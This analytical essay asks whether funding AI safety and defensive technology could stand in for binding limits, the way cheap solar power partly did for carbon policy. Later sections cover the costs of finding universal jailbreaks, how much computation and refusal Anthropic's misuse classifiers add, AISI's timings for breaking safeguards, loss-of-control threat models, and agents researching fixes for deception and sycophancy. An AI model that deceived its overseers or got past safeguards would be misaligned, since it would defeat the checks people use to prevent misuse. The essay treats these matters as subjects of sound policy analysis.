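# What clean-energy innovation policy implies for AI safety and defensive technology

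## What is being compared when AI safety is likened to clean energy?

Clean-energy innovation policy uses public money and purchasing to make low-carbon technologies, such as solar panels and batteries, better and cheaper. It has partly done what economists usually rely on emissions limits to do. Many buyers now choose solar power because it is cheap, whatever they think about the climate. Several researchers and technologists want to address the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, by funding technology that makes AI systems safer or protects society from their misuse. It is unclear how far such spending could replace binding limits on the most powerful AI systems.

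### An unpriced harm and two responses

A coal power station emits carbon dioxide, which warms the climate for everybody. The owner pays for the fuel, the staff and the plant, but not for the warming. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coal power costs 5 cents a unit to make and does 4 cents of damage, while a clean source costs 7 cents and does none. Society would save 2 cents a unit by switching, since coal's full cost is 9 cents, but a buyer who looks only at the bill picks coal.

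A government can close this gap in two ways. It can limit the harmful activity by banning it, capping total emissions, or charging a carbon price that adds the missing 4 cents to the price of coal power. Or it can leave coal alone and help bring the price of clean power below 5 cents, after which buyers will switch without being compelled. The second approach sets a harder target, because clean power at 7 cents would undercut coal under the carbon price but needs more than 2 cents of further savings to do so without it.

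Public support for cheaper alternatives can be technology push, which means paying for research and trial plants, or demand pull, which means paying people to buy the product, for instance through a subsidy for each solar panel. Besides increasing sales, demand pull can lower costs, because the unit cost of many products falls by a fairly regular percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, a pattern known as a learning curve.

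Much of the appeal of this route is political. According to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, carbon pricing proved hard to enact, and progress came instead from a patchwork of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. A 2026 article in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, lists carbon prices among the useful policies that the US federal government still has not adopted. But governments had to back the incentives with mandates, because companies often ignored measures, such as insulation, that would have saved them money. The energy record is therefore weak evidence for relying on innovation without any rules.

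### The AI side

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on huge amounts of data using thousands of specialised chips, and the models can write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer. This generality makes them dangerous as well as valuable, because a model that can find software flaws for repair can also find them for a break-in.

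Writers on AI safety usually distinguish misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as making a biological weapon. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a system deletes records its owner wanted tidied. Loss of control is the most disputed danger. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define it as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that do not match people's collective interests, and they regard it as the default outcome if companies soon build systems far beyond human ability. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of this outcome. Many experts consider it much less likely.

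Like coal, a risky AI model can harm outsiders. Its developer earns the revenue, but strangers bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. However, carbon dioxide emissions can be measured and their effect is roughly known, while nobody can yet measure well how likely a model is to cause harm.

The work that governments might pay for falls under headings that are easy to blur:

- Safety technology makes an AI system itself less likely to cause harm. An example is alignment training, in which developers reward a model for doing what its users and makers intend. Safeguards belong here too: these are measures that a company adds to a deployed model to stop misuse, such as a filter that screens requests and answers.
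- Security keeps an AI system out of the wrong hands. An example is the protection of a model's weights, the numbers that encode everything it has learned, against theft by a rival company or state.
- Defensive technology protects society from harm whatever its source. An example is automated software repair, which closes holes in the programs that hospitals and banks run before an attacker finds them.

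The difference matters most when somebody behaves badly. Alignment training does not protect against a developer who skips it, but a patched program resists attackers even if their AI models have no safeguards.

Clean energy doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the risky technology, from substitutes, which deliver the same benefit with less risk. His example of a safety technology is carbon capture, which removes emissions from a fossil-fuel plant that keeps running, and his example of a substitute is solar power. Alignment training looks more like carbon capture, because it improves a frontier model rather than supplying a product people could use instead. It may also make the model more useful, in which case economists would call it a complement. Most AI safety work therefore does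 not resemble substitutes such as solar power, where energy policy has its best record.

### From Bostrom to d/acc

The comparison rests on the idea of "differential technological development", which predates cheap solar power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in a paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*. He argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that no ban will be perfect. An imperfect ban is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could end humanity. People can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, so Bostrom concluded that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this meant speeding up vaccines,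 sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons.

Bostrom still wanted restrictions. In the same paper, he imagined a laboratory close to achieving molecular manufacturing and called for temporary limits on the technology's use, thorough monitoring and, as a last resort, force against states that refused to join. He also included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to promote because it could help against other dangers, though he acknowledged that it had dangers of its own. Barnett and Scher would now make superintelligence the first technology to stop. Anyone who wants to speed up good technologies must first decide which ones are good, and informed people disagree about that.

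The link to clean energy came twenty years later. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues opened *Differential technology development* (2022) with the example of low-emission technology and proposed the same approach for synthetic biology and AI. Their position on restriction later became slightly stronger. In the original abstract, they suggested that it may help to "delay" risk-increasing technologies. In the December 2023 revision, they changed this to "delay or halt" and added that the approach does not replace broader governance of innovation. They kept "delay or halt" in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Sandberg, one of the co-authors, puts more emphasis on building. In his own chapter he concentrates on speeding up protective technology, which he thinks deserves more study, but he accepts that slowing risky technology can be important.

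Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a much larger audience in November 2023. His 10,000-word essay *My techno-optimism* responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin called his programme d/acc, or defensive acceleration; the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants to build protective technology quickly and avoid handing control to a central authority. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology is very harmful, but he thinks AI is fundamentally different from other inventions and deserves unusual care. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that this position is not simply "stop" or "go faster".

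In a follow-up essay of January 2025, Buterin gave more detail about restrictions. He favoured legal liability for harm from AI and, in case that proved too weak, discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power for a year or two. None of these writers proposes innovation as a complete replacement for limits, but they differ over how much to rely on limits and how early to impose them.

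### Why rely on innovation?

Innovation needs very little agreement. Sandberg draws here on the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises when any one actor can bring about a result for everyone. If each of n independent actors has a probability p of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 20 AI developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to build something dangerous, the chance that at least one builds it is about 64%. A voluntary limit works only if all 20 keep to it. The same arithmetic helps protective projects. If 20 funders each have a 5% chance of backing a new vaccine platform, the chance that it gets funding is also about 64%, and it needs only one of them.

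The benefits also cross borders without a treaty. A software repair protects computers in other countries, just as a cheap solar panel undercuts coal in a country with no climate policy. A restriction binds only the people within its reach, and it may backfire before it takes effect. The "green paradox" is the claim that announcing future limits on fossil fuels can raise their use now. Researchers also fight threats to their funding and welcome new grants, so Sandberg expects that speeding up development will often be politically easier than a ban.

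The strength of this case for AI depends on how well restrictions would work. Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests they tend to succeed when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when a single body makes and enforces the rules. US export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code is easy to copy. Bans on human reproductive cloning held, in his view, because hardly anyone wanted it.

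Frontier AI is a mixed case. Demand is enormous and several states are competing, which counts against a ban. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, that installations of this size can be detected, and that a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Bostrom limited his pessimism about bans to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Frontier AI currently needs large factories, so his argument applies to it less strongly than his followers sometimes assume. The argument could apply more strongly later. Sastry and colleagues warn that more efficient methods, and small specialised models with dangerous abilities, could escape controls on computing power.

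### Why innovation may not be enough

Barnett and Scher argue against relying on defence. They expect that, without restrictions, highly capable models will spread to many actors, including terrorists. Threats of retaliation will not deter someone who is willing to die, so society would need to quickly develop an adequate defence against every weapon such people could build. Barnett and Scher doubt this will happen, because some weapons, particularly biological ones, look much easier to make than to stop.

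Defences would have to succeed in every domain, which is hard even on generous assumptions. If there were five independent domains and defences had a 90% chance of holding in each, they would hold in all five only 59% of the time. Better defences against human attackers would also not be enough to prevent loss of control, which Barnett and Scher say also requires solving alignment. They would prefer governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use it for an internationally coordinated halt.

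This argument is strong against relying on defence alone but much weaker against using defence at all. Barnett and Scher grant that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks, and that controls on the supply of dangerous materials would improve its chances. The requirement that defence work in every domain concerns catastrophes; against fraud or ordinary break-ins, a defence that works half the time still prevents much of the harm. Their claim about biological weapons is an expectation, and they list the viability of defence under light regulation among the questions for further research. A worldwide halt would also have to hold nearly everywhere, and they concede that it would be hard to implement. Since both defences and bans are imperfect, the more natural conclusion is to want some of each, unless one of them turns out to be nearly useless or ruinously expensive.

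Time is a separate difficulty. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* estimates that solar panels cost roughly 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023. That price decline took most of the five decades. AI is moving much faster. The essay concludes that if safety work cannot keep up, regulation will have to slow AI development.

### Conditions for the comparison to hold

Nielsen (2024) describes the underlying task as aligning the institutions of a liberal society, including markets, with differential technological development. Subsidies did some of this for clean energy by making the safer product the one buyers wanted anyway. Four things would have to be true for spending on AI safety and defence to replace limits in a similar way.

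- Safety gets cheaper. The cost of reaching a given level of safety has to fall as developers gain experience, and that cost includes delay and lost performance as well as money. For solar power, anyone can check the price per watt. AI safety has no agreed unit.
- Safety displaces the danger. Solar power helps the climate only to the extent that people burn less fuel. Safer AI would likewise have to lead to fewer dangerous systems in use, or defences would have to remove the harm those systems can do. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is pessimistic on this point: safe AI is unlikely ever to beat unsafe AI on economic merit, as clean power now often beats coal.
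- Developers and users do not spend the gains on more risk. Drivers of efficient cars may drive further, which cancels part of the fuel saving (a rebound effect), and people who feel protected may take more chances (risk compensation). An AI company with better safeguards might release a more powerful model sooner. Safety research can also raise AI capability as a side effect, which researchers call a capability externality.
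- The people who must adopt the technology do so. Buyers of cheap solar power need no persuading, but a safety measure that brings its user no benefit can sit idle. Sandberg recalls the electronic locks that the United States ordered for its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented them and lagged for years in putting them into service, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

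## How did solar panels and batteries become cheap, and how far did that cut emissions?

Solar panels and batteries became cheap over decades, while factories made more and more of them and governments paid for much of the early output. Economists disagree about how much of the price fall came from the increase in production itself. Cheap clean technology has since substantially slowed the growth of carbon dioxide emissions but has not yet produced a lasting decline.

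### Wright's law

The learning curve goes back to 1936, when the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright described it for the labour cost of building planes. His rule, often called Wright's law, can be written as:

cost = c₀ · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, c₀ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). With b at 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%. Ten doublings then cut the cost by about 89%, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. Ten doublings require roughly a thousand times as much cumulative production, which a young industry can reach in a couple of decades but an old one such as coal power cannot.

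The rule later spread beyond aircraft. According to Phenomenal World's *Learning Curves* (2023), the Boston Consulting Group began promoting it to companies in the 1960s and widened "cost" to include research, advertising and overheads. Even with this broader definition, people kept the rule of thumb that learning rates cluster around 20%. By the late 1990s the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, was recommending the curve to calculate the "learning investment" in a new technology, meaning the extra money somebody must pay until it can compete.

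This bill depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that manufacturers have made a million units of a product that now costs $100, and that its rival costs $50. At a 20% learning rate, the new product's cost falls to $50 once cumulative output reaches about 8.6 million units, and the extra payments up to that point total about $107 million. At a 10% learning rate, it takes about 96 million units, and the extra payments total about $790 million. Halving the learning rate therefore makes the programme more than seven times as expensive. A government has to commit its money before it knows which rate it will get.

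### What happened to prices

Solar panel prices have fallen 400-fold since 1975, and the decline continued in recent years. Phenomenal World reports that in the ten years to 2023, the cost of large solar projects fell by 70%, onshore wind farms by 39% and lithium-ion batteries by 82%. *Global Electricity Review 2026*, a yearly survey by the clean-energy think tank Ember, reports that battery costs fell a further 20% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, a total of 56% over the two years.

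According to Ember, world solar generation grew nearly elevenfold between 2015 and 2025, or about 3.4 doublings. If cumulative production grew at a similar pace in the decade to 2023, the 70% fall in the cost of solar projects implies that costs fell by roughly 30% with each doubling. This learning rate is higher than Wright's rule of thumb, though it covers land, labour and finance as well as panels.

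### Who paid for the early output

Researchers at Bell Labs in the United States invented the modern solar cell. Donald (2025) points out in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* that they used properties of silicon already known from semiconductor research. The first cells cost far too much for ordinary power supply, and early customers were those with no good alternative, such as satellite operators.

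Governments then created larger markets. Japan subsidised panels on individual buildings. Germany went further in 2000 by guaranteeing owners of new solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. This made panels a safe investment even though solar power cost much more than coal power. German customers paid the difference through a surcharge on their electricity bills.

China greatly increased the scale of panel manufacturing. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, attribute some of the most dramatic advances in solar technology to a concerted Chinese policy of building up the industry. By their figures, China's solar capacity has grown from 0.03 gigawatts in 2000 to about 610 gigawatts. According to Ember, China installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2025.

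The United States did much of the research and development, Japan and Germany created much of the early demand, and China provided the mass production. None of them planned the whole sequence.

The subsidies are hard to add up because they took so many forms and ran for so long. To give an idea of the scale, Donald writes that the United States was on track to spend roughly $360 billion on clean technology under the Inflation Reduction Act, its 2022 climate law. That sum covers much more than solar panels and batteries. Such spending also does not reliably lower prices, as the history of nuclear power shows.

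### Did the extra output cause the savings?

Many economists distrust learning curves. Phenomenal World summarises their objection as being that the curve combines the effects of workers and engineers learning by doing, economies of scale in bigger factories, and large firms' power to demand lower prices from suppliers. Lower costs may also cause higher output, rather than the reverse. If silicon becomes cheaper for some unrelated reason, panels become cheaper, more people buy them, and cumulative output rises. Costs then fall as output rises, as Wright's formula predicts, even though the extra output caused none of the saving.

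By Ember's estimate, battery storage installations grew by 46% in 2025, to 250 gigawatt-hours. Even if nobody had installed a battery before 2024, cumulative installations would have grown to only about two and a half times their level at the start of 2025. At a 20% learning rate, meaning that costs fall by 20% each time cumulative installations double, that growth would cut costs by about 25%, yet they fell by 45%. Other causes, such as cheaper materials or fiercer price competition, probably explain much of the rest.

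Part of the objection matters little to a government deciding whether to subsidise demand. If subsidised orders lead a company to build a bigger factory that is cheaper to run, the subsidy has worked, even if the company's engineers learned nothing from the extra production. Reverse causation and input prices are more serious objections, because those savings would have happened without the subsidy. The German tariff partly answers this worry. People bought panels while they were still expensive because the state had fixed the price of the power, and later price falls cannot have caused those purchases. However, research and cheaper silicon were lowering costs in the same years, so the tariff cannot account for the whole decline. It seems reasonable to believe that public demand caused a large part of the fall, but not to treat a measured learning rate as the return on a subsidy.

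Learning by doing also favors whichever technology already sells the most, which for most of the last century meant fossil fuels. In Donald's economic model, stronger learning by doing makes it harder for clean technology to catch up with fossil fuels, though it helps clean technology extend its lead once it is ahead. Knowledge from other industries lets clean technology catch up, as when solar researchers borrowed from semiconductors.

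### Where clean power displaced fossil power

Clean energy has replaced fossil fuels most in electricity generation. According to Ember, renewable sources produced 33.8% of the world's electricity in 2025 and coal produced 33.0%, putting renewables ahead of coal for the first time in about a century. Solar alone supplied nearly 9%. Low-carbon generation, which includes nuclear power, grew by 887 terawatt-hours, while demand grew by 849. This covered all the new demand, so fossil generation fell by 38 terawatt-hours, or 0.2%.

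The 0.2% fall was tiny, but Ember regards it as the first to result from the growth of clean power, as Lempriere (2026) reports in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*. Earlier falls had come from recessions and other one-off events.

Fossil generation fell by 56 terawatt-hours in China and by 52 in India. Together these falls exceed the net global decline, so fossil generation must have risen by about 70 terawatt-hours in the rest of the world. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* attributes part of India's fall to an early and strong monsoon, which reduced the need for air conditioning and filled hydroelectric reservoirs. But Carbon Brief's *India’s power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge* (2026) reports that emissions from Indian power stations did not grow between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, and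 a single wet season would not explain two flat years.

American coal use rose by 10% in 2025, the IEA reports, although solar panels were cheaper than ever. Electricity demand rose strongly, with data centres making up half of the growth, and gas became more expensive. A power company that already owns a coal plant can increase its output within days if gas prices make that worthwhile.

### Replacement or addition?

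The record looks worse over twenty years, as the world now generates about 50% more electricity from fossil fuels than it did in 2005. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz and the energy scholar Vaclav Smil use figures like this to argue that new energy sources add to old ones rather than replace them.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather replies that this is the wrong comparison, because electricity demand grew by 75% over the period, mostly as poorer countries developed, and had to be met somehow. His *What if the world hadn't built wind and solar?* (2026) models a world in which wind, solar and geothermal generation stayed at its 2005 level in each of about 200 countries. It keeps demand and all other clean sources as they really were, and fills the gap with each country's own mix of coal, gas and oil. In this scenario, power-sector emissions in 2025 are 16.9 billion tonnes of carbon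 dioxide, 28% more than the actual 13.2 billion. The estimated total avoided between 2006 and 2025 is about 23 billion tonnes, ranging from 15 billion if gas had filled every gap to 30 billion if coal had.

Hausfather is right that clean power can displace fossil power even while fossil generation rises. He also cites Brantley Liddle, who found that each unit of wind and solar power displaced about one unit of fossil power. But Hausfather's own calculation assumes one-for-one displacement, so it cannot test it. Without wind and solar, people might have used less electricity because it cost more, or some governments might have built more nuclear plants. In either case, wind and solar would have cut emissions by less than he calculates.

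Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu et al., 2026) gives by far the largest number, presumably because it includes older dams and reactors.

| Estimate | Technology counted | CO₂ avoided in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Solar, wind, nuclear, electric cars and heat pumps deployed since 2019 | About 3 billion tonnes |
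| Hausfather | Growth in wind, solar and geothermal power since 2005 | 3.7 billion tonnes |
| Deng and colleagues | Clean electricity sources | 10.3 billion tonnes |

The IEA's estimate is the most useful here because it covers only the recent period, when solar panels and batteries were already cheap. Solar power accounts for half of the estimated cut in emissions and wind for over a third. Electric cars contribute only 0.1 billion tonnes, and emissions from some extra coal and gas burned to charge them offset part of that.

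### The rest of the energy system

Electricity makes up only about 21% of the energy that people and businesses consume, AP (2026) reports. Elsewhere, clean technology has so far mostly added to the energy supply rather than replaced fossil fuels. Demand for oil, gas and coal all rose in 2025, according to the IEA. Wind and solar power grew fivefold over the past decade, but the world's use of coal rose by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026). Dugoua and Moscona put the fossil share of primary energy, which counts fuels before they are converted into power or heat, at 85% in 2000 and 81% now.

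The gap exists partly because many activities still lack a cheap clean option. The Energy Transitions Commission (2026), a coalition of companies and institutions, estimates that clean electricity can deal with about 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly those from power generation and road transport. The other 40% come from activities such as aviation, shipping, heavy industry and farming, where clean options still cost more or have barely reached commercial scale. For example, cheap solar panels do little to cut emissions from a steelworks that needs coal to turn ore into iron as well as for heat.

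The IEA estimates that energy-related emissions rose by 0.4% in 2025 to a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, which would be the first annual fall since the pandemic year of 2020. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) notes that emissions could still rise slightly, because the projection ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%.

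Even if the fall is real, clean technology caused only part of it. Oil emissions are down 1.9%, mainly because the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made oil scarce and expensive. Coal emissions are up 0.6%. Corinne Le Quéré, one of the researchers, expects a rebound once the oil crisis passes, according to The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

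Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the extra emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It also reports that 40 economies grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly reducing their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the previous decade. Those 40 produce about a quarter of the world's fossil emissions.

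### How much did limits contribute?

None of these figures isolates the effect of clean technology, because many of the countries that built it also taxed carbon, capped emissions or closed coal plants. Evidence on the separate effects of policies is harder to find.

In the broadest study, *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022. Their method builds on "difference-in-differences", which compares the change in emissions where a policy took effect with the change over the same years where it did not. They used machine learning to search many countries and sectors for large breaks in emissions. They identified 63 successful interventions, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. They emphasise the role of carbon prices and other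 price-based measures in well-designed combinations of policies.

Two of the study's success stories, British electricity and American road transport, combined support for clean products with pressure on polluting ones. The British government subsidised renewable power, set a minimum carbon price that made coal power more expensive, and phased out coal plants. PIK's *What Works* (2024), a press release from the Potsdam institute where several of the study's authors work, attributes the American success to tax incentives and subsidies for low-emission vehicles, together with efficiency standards.

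*What works* (2025), a summary of the findings by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that combinations of policies generally work better than single policies. It also reports that carbon pricing has not consistently reduced electricity emissions in developing countries, partly because the prices were too low. Limits that are mainly nominal also have little effect.

The study can miss the benefits of innovation policy because its method, difference-in-differences, cannot detect a benefit that both groups share. When German subsidies make solar panels cheaper, they make them cheaper everywhere, including in the comparison countries. The method is also much better at finding sudden drops in emissions than slow declines. The 63 successes are therefore useful evidence about which policies cut emissions quickly at home, but they provide very little evidence about the value of lowering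 a technology's world price over thirty years.

Stricter climate policies seem to reduce national emissions modestly. *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions* (2024) uses data from 1971 to 2016 and an index of how strict each country's climate policies are. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a substantial tightening, was associated with emissions per person about 1.5% lower in the short run and 6% lower in the long run. Most of the period predates cheap solar power.

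In Donald's model of American transport and electricity, emissions fall only slowly if governments subsidise clean technology and never price carbon. Better clean technology draws buyers away from fossil fuels, but it also makes the whole economy more productive, and a more productive economy uses more energy of every kind. He concludes that subsidies alone are "not a viable path to decarbonization". Even a weak carbon price avoids most of the loss from going without one. In the model, a rising price that starts at a tenth of the damage from carbon eventually pushes fossil technology out of production. This is a working paper whose results depend on how well patent citations measure the flow of ideas, so its long-run forecasts deserve caution. The argument for pairing subsidies with at least a small carbon price does not depend on the exact numbers.

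Some buyers are now switching to solar for reasons that have little to do with climate rules. The Philippines imported about three times as many Chinese solar products in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, AP reports, and installers there and in Thailand describe customers worried about fuel prices and power cuts. Sales like these are the closest thing to a test of whether innovation can cut emissions without legal limits. However, they are recent, and a war contributed by making fossil fuels more expensive, much as a carbon price would have.

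IEA figures give a rough estimate of how far innovation substituted for limits on emissions. Energy-related emissions in 2025 were about 5% above their 2019 level, and would have been about 13% above it without the clean technology deployed in between. That technology therefore prevented about three-fifths of the growth that would otherwise have occurred, though some of it was deployed because of carbon prices and mandates. A binding cap at the 2019 level would have had to prevent all of the growth, and a lower cap would have had to cut emissions further.

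## Does making AI safe get cheaper with experience?

Cheap solar power partly took the place of limits. Spending on AI safety could do the same only if experience made any given level of safety cheaper to reach. Some individual safeguards have become much cheaper to run, but it is harder to say whether safety as a whole has become cheaper, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it.

### What would a unit of safety be?

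Price per watt can track the cost of solar panels over time because a watt does the same job today as it did in 1975. AI developers can report how much they spent on safety, but they have no comparable unit for measuring how much safety they got for it.

It is easier to measure what developers gave up. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the performance, money or time a developer sacrifices by adding a safety measure, compared with releasing the same system without it. A filter that needs extra computing power costs money, and one that blocks harmless questions makes the product less useful. Months of testing delay the release.

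Part of the tax shows up in test scores. Anthropic sells its best Claude model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards. Logan Kelly reports on the blog of Waxell, a software vendor, that Fable scored 55.8% on a test of command-line computer work and that Mythos, with lighter safeguards, scored 60.9%. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but this is the right kind of comparison because both forms use the same underlying model.

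*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, covers independent tests of the earlier Fable 5, whose safeguards send sensitive requests to a weaker model. In one set of tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those that went to the weaker model. Its overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If those tasks were no harder than the others, the safeguards lowered the overall pass rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The loss is far larger for somebody whose work lies mostly in the diverted areas.

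The tax does not measure what the money buys. One candidate for the missing unit is the cost of defeating a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests of a given kind. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that tests AI security, reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those two is above $14,200.

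The dollar cost of jailbreaking a model is a good starting measure because other testers can repeat it when new models come out. However, it depends on the tester's skill and tools, and it covers only misuse. A model that is very expensive to jailbreak could still delete a customer's records by accident.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

The best data on how the cost of a single safeguard has changed over time come from Anthropic's misuse classifiers. These are smaller AI models that read conversations with the main model and block those that seem to be about topics such as chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language, and used a language model to turn it into training examples. They then trained one classifier to check requests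 and another to check answers.

In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also increased the share of real requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, which human testers attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused far more requests than the later version, so the human tests do not establish how much robustness the later version gains from its 23.7% overhead.

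In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described building the successor in stages. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation. Next they added a classifier that needed less computation to screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced this screening classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer.

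| System | Computation (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last saving came mostly from the first stage, which accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's cost because it read everything. The second stage handled roughly 10% of traffic and accounted for the rest, about 6.4 points on the table's scale. The probe that replaced the first stage costs almost nothing and passes on only about 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the second stage's cost to about 3.5 points, which matches the reported figure.

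The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold fall in computation relative to the exchange classifier, which needed more computation than the first generation. Relative to the first generation, the fall is about 29-fold. If the first generation still added 23.7% to computation, the new system would add about 0.8%, which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

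The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design and recalibrated its sensitivity, it refused only 0.073% of real requests. From that baseline, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. A developer can always cut refusals by making a classifier less sensitive, so a refusal rate means little without a measure of robustness.

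The robustness figures rest on very few high-risk vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as weak as the first generation, testers would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation, so some improvement is likely. Its size is uncertain, especially because the testers' questions and rewards changed between rounds.

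Even with these reservations, a safety classifier that once added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model now adds about 1%. The cost of solar panels never fell this fast. But the saving came mainly from new designs and newer underlying models, and there is no sign that screening more conversations lowered the cost. In energy-policy terms, it looks more like a return on research than learning by doing. A saving this large also can't be repeated, because so little of the cost is left to cut. The main remaining drawback is that the classifier blocks some harmless requests.

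### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured progress in safeguards by how long they take to break. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second, about a 40-fold increase.

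This is encouraging, but two models are too few to show a trend. The first took only 10 minutes because the expert could use a publicly known weakness, whereas the second required a new method. Biological misuse is also one of the areas that companies defend most heavily, and AISI often found safeguards in other areas much easier to get past.

The attacks also succeeded in both cases, and AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Seven hours is one working day for one expert, and a hostile government could easily afford to hire one. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, which matters because novices greatly outnumber experts.

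Safeguards do not seem to improve automatically as AI advances. AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness in a public attack competition (R² = 0.097). It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them. Models with downloadable weights remain especially hard to protect, since users can cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse and switch off any classifiers.

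FAR.AI's prices are similarly uneven between companies, ranging from $58 to more than $14,200. The price of a safeguard at the best company is therefore a poor measure of society's protection, because an attacker can use another company's model.

### Automating the research

The research that produces safety methods could also become cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can do some of this research. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

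For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several tests. The agents shared their scores and tried again.

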